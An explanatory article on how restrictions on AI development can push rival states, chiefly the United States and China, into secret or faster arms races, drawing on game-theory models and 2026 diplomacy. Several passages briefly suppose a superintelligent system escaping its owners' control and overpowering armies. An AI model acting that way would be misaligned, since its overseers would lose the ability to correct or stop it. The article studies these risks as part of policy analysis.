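# How AI restrictions can drive arms races: secrecy, suspected cheating and the incentive to move first

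## Restrictions on AI and the rivals they affect

An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up a military or strategic capability faster than they otherwise would, because each fears the other's build-up. Many politicians and researchers now describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as an arms race, above all between the United States and China. Some of them want to slow it with restrictions, meaning rules, agreements, pledges or trade controls intended to limit how fast or how far anyone develops AI. A restriction that both rivals obey gives them both time, but if one suspects the other of evading it, they may race harder and more secretly than they would have without it.

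Suppose that two states, A and B, agree not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of compute, the computing power used to make and run it. A year later, an informant tells A's intelligence service that B is training a model far above the limit in a data centre hidden inside a mountain. The informant may be wrong, or the data centre may exist but only be running weather simulations. A's leaders cannot tell, and waiting is risky because, if the report is true, every month of A's restraint adds a month to B's lead. So they secretly start their own programme as insurance, and B's spies hear of it. B had kept the agreement, but it now has good evidence that A has not, so it starts a secret programme too, and the false rumour that B was cheating becomes true.

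The story could also end differently. A might ask for an explanation and get one, B might open the mountain to visitors, or A might decide that one informant's report isn't enough reason to give up the agreement. Without the agreement, the two states would still have been suspicious of each other, because both would have trained models as large as they liked and wondered how far the other had got. But the agreement gives B something to hide and A a reason to think it is foolish to hold back. Whether these effects outweigh the time gained depends a good deal on the kind of restriction.

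### Whom a restriction binds

The example of the mountain data centre assumes an agreed halt, in which rivals promise each other to stop or slow the same work. Each rival worries about whether the others are complying and also has trouble proving its own compliance. Any work that a restriction forbids is a breach, whether it is done openly or in secret.

A national law binds only the companies and laboratories within one country's reach. The government can use courts and investigators to enforce the law on private firms, but it is harder for foreigners to know whether the government also applies it to its own military and intelligence laboratories. A rival country has promised nothing, so it can continue the restricted work openly and no one can accuse it of cheating.

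A pledge binds the company that makes it, but the company often faces no penalty beyond embarrassment for breaking it. In October 2026, President Donald Trump announced a voluntary accord on AI signed by the leaders of six large US technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A company's compliance with such a pledge is in doubt, and its competitors' doubts matter most because their own restraint may depend on whether it complies.

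A trade control is different because the state that imposes it wants to hold back someone else. US limits on selling advanced AI chips to China are the main example, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported new ones the day after the two countries' presidents met in November. China never agreed to these limits, so it breaks no promise by building the best AI it can. The doubt is about whether exporters, middlemen and buyers comply. Such a control may also strengthen the target's resolve. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators expect more curbs only to push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

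The spiral in the story, in which two compliant parties persuade themselves to cheat, therefore requires an agreed halt or something close to it. A law or pledge that binds only one side fails more simply, when the side that keeps it sees an unrestricted rival pull ahead.

### The security dilemma

Neither A nor B is an aggressor, but they may still end up in an arms race. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, explained why in his article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No higher authority protects states from one another, so each must protect itself, and most of the ways to do so, such as adding troops or building better missiles, also threaten its neighbours. The neighbours arm in response, which leaves the first state poorer and no safer. In a security dilemma like this, the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. Jervis's main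 contribution was to explain when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild, which he thought depended mostly on two variables.

One factor is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis divided this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces able to attack. The second is whether it is better to strike or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. When defence is cheaper, both states can be safe at once and a build-up tends to slow and stop. A crisis is dangerous if the side that strikes first wins, even when both states would prefer peace.

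The other variable is whether a state can tell its rival's offensive preparations from defensive ones. A fortress is plainly defensive, but a tank division can defend a border or cross it. If a state can tell the difference, states that are content with what they have can recognise one another, aggressors reveal themselves by the weapons they buy, and a treaty can ban offensive weapons and allow defensive ones. Jervis combined the two variables into four situations.

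| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | The most dangerous case: even peaceful states must arm as aggressors do | The dilemma persists, but both states can be safe at once |
| **Preparations look different** | No dilemma, though aggression is possible; a build-up gives warning | The safest case |

Jervis was writing about armies and territory, so his scheme needs some care when applied to AI. It is unclear whether AI favours attack or defence. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the attacker who exploits them and the defender who repairs them, and the balance may shift from one year to the next. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, emphasise the benefit to attackers,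 because AI lowers the barriers to sophisticated cyberattacks.

Military preparations involving AI are hard to tell apart from civilian ones. The chips that train a model to design medicines can train one to design pathogens, and a single model may be able to do both. A data center looks much the same whether it serves a bank or an air force. An analyst can measure a missile's range, but a model's military value depends on how people use it, which can change overnight without any new construction. Xiao and colleagues warn that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may also find it harder to distinguish a malfunction from a deliberate attack, and may mistake a failure for a hostile act.

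Limits on training compute are partly a response to the difficulty of judging a model's purpose. Outsiders can hardly tell what a rival's model is for, but they might be able to tell how much computing went into training it. However, the same chips can serve lawful customers one week and train a forbidden model the next, which is one of several reasons why AI is hard to inspect.

### What a lead is worth, and what a rival does about it

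How much A should worry about the mountain depends on the first-mover advantage, which is what a side gains by reaching a capability before its rival. If B's lead would last six months and B could do nothing irreversible in that time, a hidden breach would do A fairly little harm. A breach might be much more harmful if it led to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The first state to have it could perhaps disarm its rival, or use it to improve its AI so quickly that nobody ever caught up.

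Nobody knows which of these is nearer the truth, but officials act on what they believe. In June 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has taken part in the AI talks with China, called China's getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A government that believes this will take even a rumour of cheating seriously.

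A government can respond to a rival's AI project in two ways. It can speed up its own work by spending more, leaving the agreement or secretly breaching it. Speeding up leaves the rival's project alone, and the government can partly reverse it, but it helps only a state that still has some chance of catching up, and it gives up the caution for which the state accepted the restriction. Or the government can attack the rival's project with sabotage, malicious code or bombs. An attack will tempt a state that has fallen too far behind to catch up, and it may start a war.

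A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack comes from the belief that the rival is about to attack. If A bombs the mountain because the model inside would give B the upper hand next year, the attack is preventive. If A strikes tonight because it expects B to turn a finished model on A's command networks in the morning, the attack is pre-emptive. Jervis's question about timing applies to the pre-emptive case, because both sides have less reason to hurry when their forces can survive a first blow. Such forces do less to reduce the preventive motive, which depends on a forecast of who will be stronger. A restriction that both sides visibly keep can change that forecast, but A's forecast gets worse if it believes B is evading the restriction.

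### Official diplomacy in December 2026

The United States and China now often discuss AI but have agreed on almost nothing that would slow its development. Xiao and colleagues date the first intergovernmental meeting on AI to May 2024, in Geneva. That November, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden endorsed the principle that humans must always control nuclear weapons. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to launch a new dialogue on AI. They met again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Bessent expected a fourth meeting in Miami, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

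Each side produced a written record of the Washington visit. In the Chinese record, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the two sides agree to set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

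The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), matches the Chinese list on the dialogue and the channel, but it calls the technology "super intelligence" where the Chinese list uses "AI". Both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to the White House account quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). More seriously, the fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan pointed out, and by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

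Such a channel would help A and B somewhat. B could warn A that a runaway program was an accident, and A could ask about the mountain, though it would still be unable to verify B's answer.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It came "without a commitment to slow AI development", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). After the meeting, on 19 November, the two sides gave different accounts. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

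The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement. In it, Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, but this is his own statement and is not specifically about the military. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

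Even as Bessent describes it, the understanding covers how armies use AI and does not limit what anyone may build. The same is true of the 2024 principle on nuclear weapons. As of early December 2026, no inspected limit on AI development is in force between the two powers, and neither has published an agreed limit of any other kind. This is partly because, as Xiao and colleagues note, mutual transparency about strategic weapons is hard to achieve, and problems of trust and verification (collecting and judging evidence on whether a rival complies) already burden arms control between the two countries.

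Britain wants a broader agreement, and on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks somewhat resemble inspection, but a state can submit to them and still develop AI as fast as it likes. American support is also doubtful. Stan reported that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

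Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The magazine Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. If it did, American companies would have to stop this work without any promise from Chinese companies to do the same, and Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe that the Pentagon's laboratories had stopped too.

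## When a restriction makes cheating pay

Once A and B have signed their agreement on training compute, each has to decide whether to keep it without seeing what the other has decided. There are four possible outcomes, and game theorists label A's payoffs in them R (reward), T (temptation), P (punishment) and S (sucker).

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | R | S |
| **A races** | T | P |

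A payoff is what an outcome is worth to A's leaders, counting everything they care about, including safety, power and any penalty for getting caught. B has its own table, perhaps with different numbers. Most writers on AI races agree that A would rather see both sides hold back than both race, so R exceeds P. They also agree that if B is racing, A would rather race too, so P exceeds S. They disagree about T, the payoff to A from racing alone.

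If A gains more from racing while B holds back (T) than from both holding back (R), the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing, whatever B does, although both would prefer that neither raced than that both did. Trust doesn't help, because A would cheat even if it were certain that B was complying. If R exceeds T, the game is a trust dilemma, in which A prefers to hold back if B does and races only if it expects B to race.

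How sure of B does A have to be? Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B is complying. On average, holding back is then worth pR + (1 − p)S to A, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is at least as good when

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The fraction on the right is the required confidence, the lowest probability of B complying at which A does at least as well by holding back. P − S is what A loses by holding back when B cheats, and R − T is what A loses by cheating when B complies. If R is 10, T is 8, P is 4 and S is 0, the required confidence is 4/(2 + 4), or 67%. A should then keep the agreement if it thinks the odds are at least two to one that B is keeping it too.

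### What a halt does to the payoffs

The agreement itself can change these payoffs. Without it, a state that sprints competes with a rival working at its usual speed. Under a halt that the rival obeys, the cheat faces less competition, so racing alone may be worth more. If T rises from 8 to 9, the required confidence rises to 4/(1 + 4), or 80%. The cheat's lead may also last longer, because the side that complied has let its best projects lapse. If that lowers S from 0 to −4 while T stays at 8, the required confidence is 8/(2 + 8), also 80%. If both changes happen, it is 89%. If T rises above 10, the agreement has turned a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

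The temptation to cheat may grow the longer a pause lasts. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) supposes that the stock of compute keeps doubling every six months during a pause, even though nobody is allowed to train stronger models with it. The weaker power in this example starts six months behind. It needs 12 months to reach the level where the stronger power stopped if it cheats at the start of the pause, but less than six if it waits two years, because by then it has many more chips.

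On the other hand, a signed agreement should also raise p, because promises, inspections and regular talks give A reasons to believe that B is holding back. Suppose that before the agreement A needed 67% confidence and had only 40%, so it raced. If the agreement raises the confidence A needs to 80% and its actual confidence to 85%, A will comply. If A's confidence reaches only 75%, A will cheat, even though 75% would have been enough for it to hold back under the old payoffs.

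An agreement can also make compliance more valuable. Gan finds that a pause lasts longer if both countries commit to matching safety research, because the research raises the value of staying in and lowers the value of breaking out. If such research raised R to 12, with T at 9, P at 4 and S at 0, the required confidence would fall to 57%.

### Where the payoffs come from

The numbers so far are invented, but Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who work at the American research organisation RAND, derive the payoffs from assumptions about the technology in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Their paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

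In the model, two identical countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one will develop AGI. The country that develops it gets a large prize, and the other gets a smaller one because it can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing it. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance is below half. If either accelerates, both suffer the same harm, which represents misuse, loss of control, war and other dangers of haste.

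Suppose the first prize is worth 100 and the second 20, and a cautious country has a 25% chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, for a gain of 20, a quarter of the 80-point difference between the prizes. If the shared cost is 15, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared cost is 25, each prefers caution as long as the other is cautious. With the model's payoffs, the required confidence in the formula above equals the gain from speed divided by the shared cost, which is 80% when the cost is 25 and 50% when it is 40.

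In the model, a strict halt can fail because it makes cheating more rewarding. A country at the baseline pace is still developing AI. If a halt makes it do much less, its chance of beating a cheat might fall from 25% to 10%, which would raise the gain from racing alone from 20 to 32. That gain would exceed the shared cost of 25, turning the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. A mild limit may therefore hold when a strict one would not, unless the strict one is much easier to inspect.

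Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose each round until AGI arrives, earning money in the meantime from the lesser systems they build. In one version, each country picks a pace and keeps it. Countries in a prisoner's dilemma can then stay cautious only if caution earns more per round before AGI than accelerating alone does. When the shared cost is 15, the difference must be about 0.6 a round if AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each round, and 5 a round if the chance is one in two. This condition is hard to meet, because a country that accelerates would normally expect to sell better products along the way.

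Punishment makes caution much easier to sustain. Suppose both countries hold back until one cheats, and both then accelerate for good. The cheating country gets a head start of only one round, and the race it starts will eventually leave it 15 worse off. If interim earnings are the same at either pace and AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each round, the head start is worth a tenth of 20, or 2, so the country loses by cheating. It would gain only if the chance of AGI arriving in the next round were above 75%. But the punishment works only if the other country notices the breach before the round ends. A longer detection lag (the time it takes to learn of a breach) gives the cheating country a longer head start.

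*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), by another RAND author, models the United States and China as rivals that can sabotage each other. Cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but in a single round both choose sabotage. Repeated play makes the rivalry worse, as do the "wonder weapons" that AGI might produce and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology. Repeated dealings between rivals therefore do not guarantee restraint, and much depends on what each can do to the other in the meantime.

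Abraham and colleagues list the main simplifications in their model. It assumes that AGI is certain to arrive, that there are only two competitors, that the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and that a country that falls behind gains nothing by learning from the leader's mistakes. It also assumes that both countries know all the payoffs and agree about the danger, which is the most important simplification for a study of suspicion. In practice, A has to guess B's type, meaning its private motives and circumstances. If B fears AI less than A does, B may be in a prisoner's dilemma while A is in a trust dilemma.

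### Equal and unequal rivals

Real rivals are seldom identical. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one state be ahead of the other, and ask when each would race towards superintelligence and when it would pause. Four variables decide the answer:

- the capability gap between the front-runner and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, which runs from nothing to everything;
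- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, as a multiple of the value of winning safely;
- technological uncertainty, which determines how reliably the more capable state wins.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that wins after pausing has none. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and respondents to an earlier survey put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. The 15% figure is a compromise between these answers, and nobody has measured the risk.

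The model produces four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause. In Preemption both race. Trust is the trust dilemma, where either outcome can last and each state's choice depends on what it expects of the other. In Subversion the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. For two equally capable states, the paper's formulas give these limits for the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence:

| Conditions | Both race if the cost is below | Trust dilemma if the cost is between | Both pause if the cost is above |
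|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |

Within the trust dilemma, the required confidence varies widely. Under the first row's conditions, it is 79% if the cost is twice the value of a safe win and 20% if the cost is five times that value. Uncertainty encourages restraint because a state gains less from cutting corners when the faster state may still lose.

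A race is more likely between near-equals because speed can decide who wins. Under the same conditions, a state that races while an equal rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. A front-runner with a 95% chance could raise it only to 99%, which is hardly worth a 15% risk of catastrophe. But the laggard can raise its chance from 5% to 19%, and it will race unless it considers losing control nearly four times as bad as a safe win is good. Gan also finds that similar rivals have more trouble keeping an agreement. A power that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up in the main example, but only 4.4 if it has as much compute as the leader.

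The model makes pausing look rather attractive because a state that pauses can still win, and its system is then perfectly safe. Pausing in the model is therefore closer to careful development than to a halt that stops everyone. Roussel and colleagues also treat each state as a single decision-maker that knows exactly how far ahead or behind it is.

### Which game describes the race

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They grant, as advocates of an American race assume, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care above all about survival. If that is true, a state close to superintelligence gives its rivals a reason to attack before it finishes. If the state does finish, it may lose control of a system that can defeat the strongest armies.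 Even a system that obeys its owners would let a handful of people overpower the rest of their own country, which would threaten the democracy the race was meant to defend.

On this view, seizing the prize is so dangerous because the prize is so large, and T stays well below R. The payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's example are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a race and 0 for holding back alone. A state then needs 11% confidence that its rival will comply, so it should comply even if it thinks the rival is probably cheating. The numbers are only illustrative, but if Katzke and Futerman are right about the dangers, the agreement would need little verification.

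*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In this model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that slows down for safety while its rival keeps going becomes less secure, so both do as little about safety as they can. The argument is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a future one. But the conclusion mostly follows from the formula for security, which has no term for a disaster.

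Gan also assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries prefer a pause to a race but each is tempted to break out of the pause. Such a pause can't rest on trust alone, but it can hold if each country gains at least as much from cooperating as it loses from the monitoring needed to deter a breakout.

The two readings differ partly over how much the winner of a race would gain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that specialists disagree about this. Some fear that superintelligence could find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts, and others expect spies to wipe out any lead quickly. A smaller or briefer lead makes racing alone less tempting and restraint less dangerous, and both effects lower the required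 confidence.

A large prize does not necessarily favour racing if the danger is also large. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, doubling both the difference between the prizes and the shared cost does not change the required confidence. Katzke and Futerman's argument requires the danger to grow faster than the prize, and they give a reason why it might. A lead can be decisive only if AI improves very quickly, because otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene. Such quick improvement leaves little time to work out how to control the AI.

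Another disagreement is about how likely loss of control is. Katzke and Futerman take no position on this, but one of their examples shows why it matters. In it, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it is about to build, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it should build the system. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% confident that China would not build one, or if it thought its own system was much more dangerous.

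The evidence on this risk is mostly expert opinion. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Roussel and colleagues think governments are taking the danger more seriously, and point to open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes since 2023. These are evidence of growing concern, but not of how much risk a government would accept to avoid defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, who fear that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

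### When both sides bear the loss

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of even an extreme disaster might not make both sides stop, because the disaster would also strike a state that waited. Tan imagines two states that are both close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays the final costs and, if the system is safe, takes the whole prize. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer the same disaster.

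Suppose that deployment costs 10, that the system has a 50% chance of being safe, and that ruin would mean a loss of 100 for each side. Considered alone, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 120, because half of the prize has to cover the 10 and an expected loss of 50. But a state that lets its rival go first faces the same expected loss of 50 and wins nothing. It should therefore deploy first if the prize is worth more than 20, because half of the prize then has to cover only the 10. When the prize is worth between 20 and 120, both states rush to deploy even though each expects a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If ruin means a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the region extends from 20 to 1,020.

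The fear of disaster can speed up deployment. If each state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, each also thinks it protects the world by deploying first. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster.

Tan's result is compatible with that of Abraham and colleagues. If B is going to cause the disaster anyway, the disaster lowers P and S by the same amount, so P − S stays the same. It does affect R − T, because a state that breaks a working halt creates a new danger. A shared disaster can therefore deter the first breach but not stop a race that has begun. As Tan explains, Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race, while in Tan's game the rival is already accelerating, which amounts to setting p at zero.

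The required confidence does not always fall as the gap between joint restraint and a joint race widens, which qualifies Katzke and Futerman's claim that it does. If P and S both fall by 10 from the original payoffs of 10, 8, 4 and 0, the gap between R and P grows from 6 to 16, but the required confidence is still 67%. The danger lowers the required confidence when it makes racing alone less attractive, or makes joining a race less attractive once the rival has started.

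Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful on the second point. In their model, the risk depends on how careful the winner is. A state that pauses while its rival races still has some chance of winning safely, so its pause makes a catastrophe less likely. Both states therefore pause when a catastrophe would be harmful enough, whatever they expect of each other. In Tan's model, the follower has no such chance. If a careful project could plausibly finish before a careless one, or protect people from it, one side's restraint would help even during a race.

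Tan suggests reducing the temptation by sharing the prize. In the example with a loss of 100, the suicide region disappears if the loser is sure of getting about 45% of the prize. But the winner would have to hand over this share when, on Tan's assumptions, nobody could force it to.

In a trust dilemma, the decision also depends on whether the rival is racing at all. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's public words and actions do not look to them like an attempt to reach superintelligence first. Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret programmes, so China could still be racing. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that a race is under way takes hold.

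## How doubt about a rival's motives spreads

Two states that would both prefer to hold back may still race because neither knows the other's motives. Suppose that A and B would each keep their agreement if they were sure of the other, but each sees a 5% chance that the other will race whatever happens, perhaps because its leaders want to dominate or don't believe that AI is dangerous. Even a risk this small could lead B to race if B is nervous enough. A has to allow for that possibility, and B has to allow for A's worry about it.

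Suppose A and B are drawn at random from a large population of states. Five per cent of the states race regardless. The required confidence of the others is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Each state knows its own figure but not its rival's, and all of them know the overall distribution.

No state can be more than 95% confident in its rival, because 5% of possible rivals are certain to race. The states that need more than 95% will therefore race as well. They make up a tenth of the remaining states, which brings the share racing to 14.5%. Every state can work this out, so none can now be more than 85.5% confident, and those that need more than that will race too. The reasoning continues until nobody holds back:

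| Highest confidence a state can have | Share of states that race |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 95% | 14.5% |
| 86% | 32.6% |
| 67% | 66.8% |
| 33% | 100% |

The rows are steps in the leaders' reasoning, with no time passing between them. This reasoning can lead to a race even if there has been no breach or rumour of one.

If the other states' required confidence instead ranges evenly from 0% to 90%, a confidence of 95% is enough for all of them, so the share racing stays at 5%. But if 12% of states raced regardless, the most nervous of the others would join them, and the share would rise gradually to 14.0%, then 15.9%, until nearly all states were racing.

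A restriction can move these numbers in either direction. If a halt raised the highest required confidence from 90% to 96% by making cheating more rewarding, some states would no longer accept a 5% risk, and the same slow climb would begin. But states that race regardless might refuse to sign or to admit inspectors. If that left them as less than 4% of the signatories, the others would all hold back again.

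### When fear reaches everyone

The example is a simple version of the model in Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). Two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, each gets 0. A government that holds back while its rival builds loses *d*. Building costs *c*, and a government that builds alone also gains *µ*, the value of being ahead.

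The cost *c* is the government's type. It covers money, conscience, domestic politics and the other uses leaders have for the resources, so outsiders can't observe it directly. If *c* is below *µ*, the government builds regardless of what its rival does. Baliga and Sjöström assume that *µ* is small, which makes such governments rare. All other governments are in a trust dilemma, and the lower a government's *c*, the more confident it must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same.

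Let F(*c*) be the share of governments with a cost of *c* or less. Fear spreads to everyone if

F(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*.

When *µ* is tiny, a government with cost *c* builds if it thinks the chance of its rival building is above *c*/*d*. If every government with a lower cost builds, that chance is F(*c*). The condition therefore means that, at every cost level, enough governments have lower costs to frighten the next one into building. At least 10% of governments must need to be 90% or more confident that their rival will build before they build themselves, at least 30% must need to be 70% or more confident, and so on.

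If the condition holds, both governments are certain to build, no matter how rare governments that build regardless are. If the condition fails and *µ* is small enough, at least some governments can hold back. They may still build, because in this model a race always sustains itself if everyone expects it.

The condition is easiest to meet when governments know little about each other. It fails if they know that nearly all building costs lie in a narrow band well above zero, because too few governments then have costs low enough to start the fear that spreads to the rest. The fear also spreads only if both governments' motives are secret. Suppose B's motives become public, and B is clearly willing to hold back despite the small risk that A is determined to race. A then has no reason to fear B, B knows this, and both can hold back. Openness on one side might therefore be enough to stop the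 fear from spreading, which matters for AI because rivals are unlikely to be equally open.

The model assumes that every government would rather build than be the only one without the weapon. But fear can make a state back down. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that aggression encourages aggression when states would lose little from conflict and gain a lot by moving first. Otherwise, a state that expects its rival to be tough has more reason to give way.

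### Talk without penalties

In the 2004 model, an arms control treaty that nobody can enforce is only talk. Such talk might seem useless, because every government wants its rival to disarm and will say whatever brings that about. If every government says the same thing, its rival learns nothing about its motives. Even a leader planning to speed up AI development in secret could join Xi and Burnham in calling for human control of AI.

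Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless find a way for talk to work. Before deciding whether to build, each government calls itself a Dove or a Hawk, and nothing stops it from lying. Normal governments, which are by far the most common, say Dove. So do the very tough ones, which include all those that build regardless. Governments in between, the fairly tough, say Hawk. What they do next depends on both messages:

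| | Rival says Dove | Rival says Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Government says Dove** | Normal governments hold back; very tough ones build | Both build |
| **Government says Hawk** | Both build | Neither builds |

No government gains by changing its message. A very tough government wants its rival unarmed, so it does best by posing as a Dove. A normal government also says Dove, because saying Hawk would get it into more arms races. A fairly tough government mostly wants to match its rival's choice, and saying Hawk lets it know what that choice will be.

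The talk works because it separates the fairly tough governments, through which fear spreads to normal ones, from the rest. When two Doves meet, each knows that the other is either normal or very tough, and the very tough are too few to frighten a normal government into building. If governments that build regardless are rare enough, the talk reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

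When governments rely on talk to build trust, a very tough government sometimes arms against a normal one that trusted it. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who accepted a naval limit of 35% of the British fleet in 1935 and didn't intend to respect it. No scheme based on talk can avoid this, because a government determined to arm will never volunteer that fact.

Real governments seem unlikely to arrive at such an arrangement. Both sides would have to understand that two "Hawk" messages lead to peace while a "Hawk" and a "Dove" lead to arming, which is not what those words usually suggest. The more obvious scheme, in which all the tough governments say "Hawk" and all the peaceful ones say "Dove", ends in an arms race. The model also allows governments to ignore each other's messages entirely, and in a prisoner's dilemma talk does not change the outcome.

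### What arming reveals

Governments also judge their rivals by what they build. Jervis thought that arms races between peaceful states arose partly because leaders failed to understand how threatening their own weapons looked. The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) that suspicion can grow even if nobody makes a mistake. In his model, a state may be greedy or want only security, and it may be trusting or afraid. A trusting state that wants only security can refrain from arming, but a frightened one may arm just as a greedy state does. Arming is therefore a reason for suspicion, but a weaker one if the rival is likely to be frightened.

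Suppose state A thinks there is a 20% chance that state B is greedy. B will certainly arm if it is greedy, but if it wants only security, it will arm only if it fears A. If half of the states that want only security are afraid, seeing B arm should raise A's estimate from 20% to 33%. If only a tenth are afraid, the estimate should rise to 71%. If all of them are afraid, arming reveals nothing and the estimate should stay at 20%. A will therefore misread B if it assumes that B knows A is harmless.

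A halt on training the largest AI models makes it more alarming for A to catch B training one. Without a halt, perhaps nine in ten well-meaning states would train such models, so catching B would raise A's estimate of the chance that B is greedy only from 20% to 22%. If a halt reduced that share to one in ten, catching B would raise the estimate to 71%. But the chance of A seeing B refrain, which in this example proves that B isn't greedy, would also rise, from 8% to 72%. All this assumes that A can see what B is doing. If B can hide its work, seeing nothing shouldn't reassure A much.

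Hawks tend to think a state that looks dangerous usually is, and Kydd's later work partly supports them. In a 2005 book, Kydd modelled spirals of mistrust between states unsure of each other's motives and beliefs. Some of these spirals are tragic, because both states want only security, but most are not. If governments' suspicions are at all accurate, they will be more common where a rival deserves them. Kydd saw the Cold War as a non-tragic spiral between a United States that wanted security and a Soviet Union that was probably expansionist. A particular suspicion may still be wrong, since tragic spirals do occur in the model and look much the same to the states involved.

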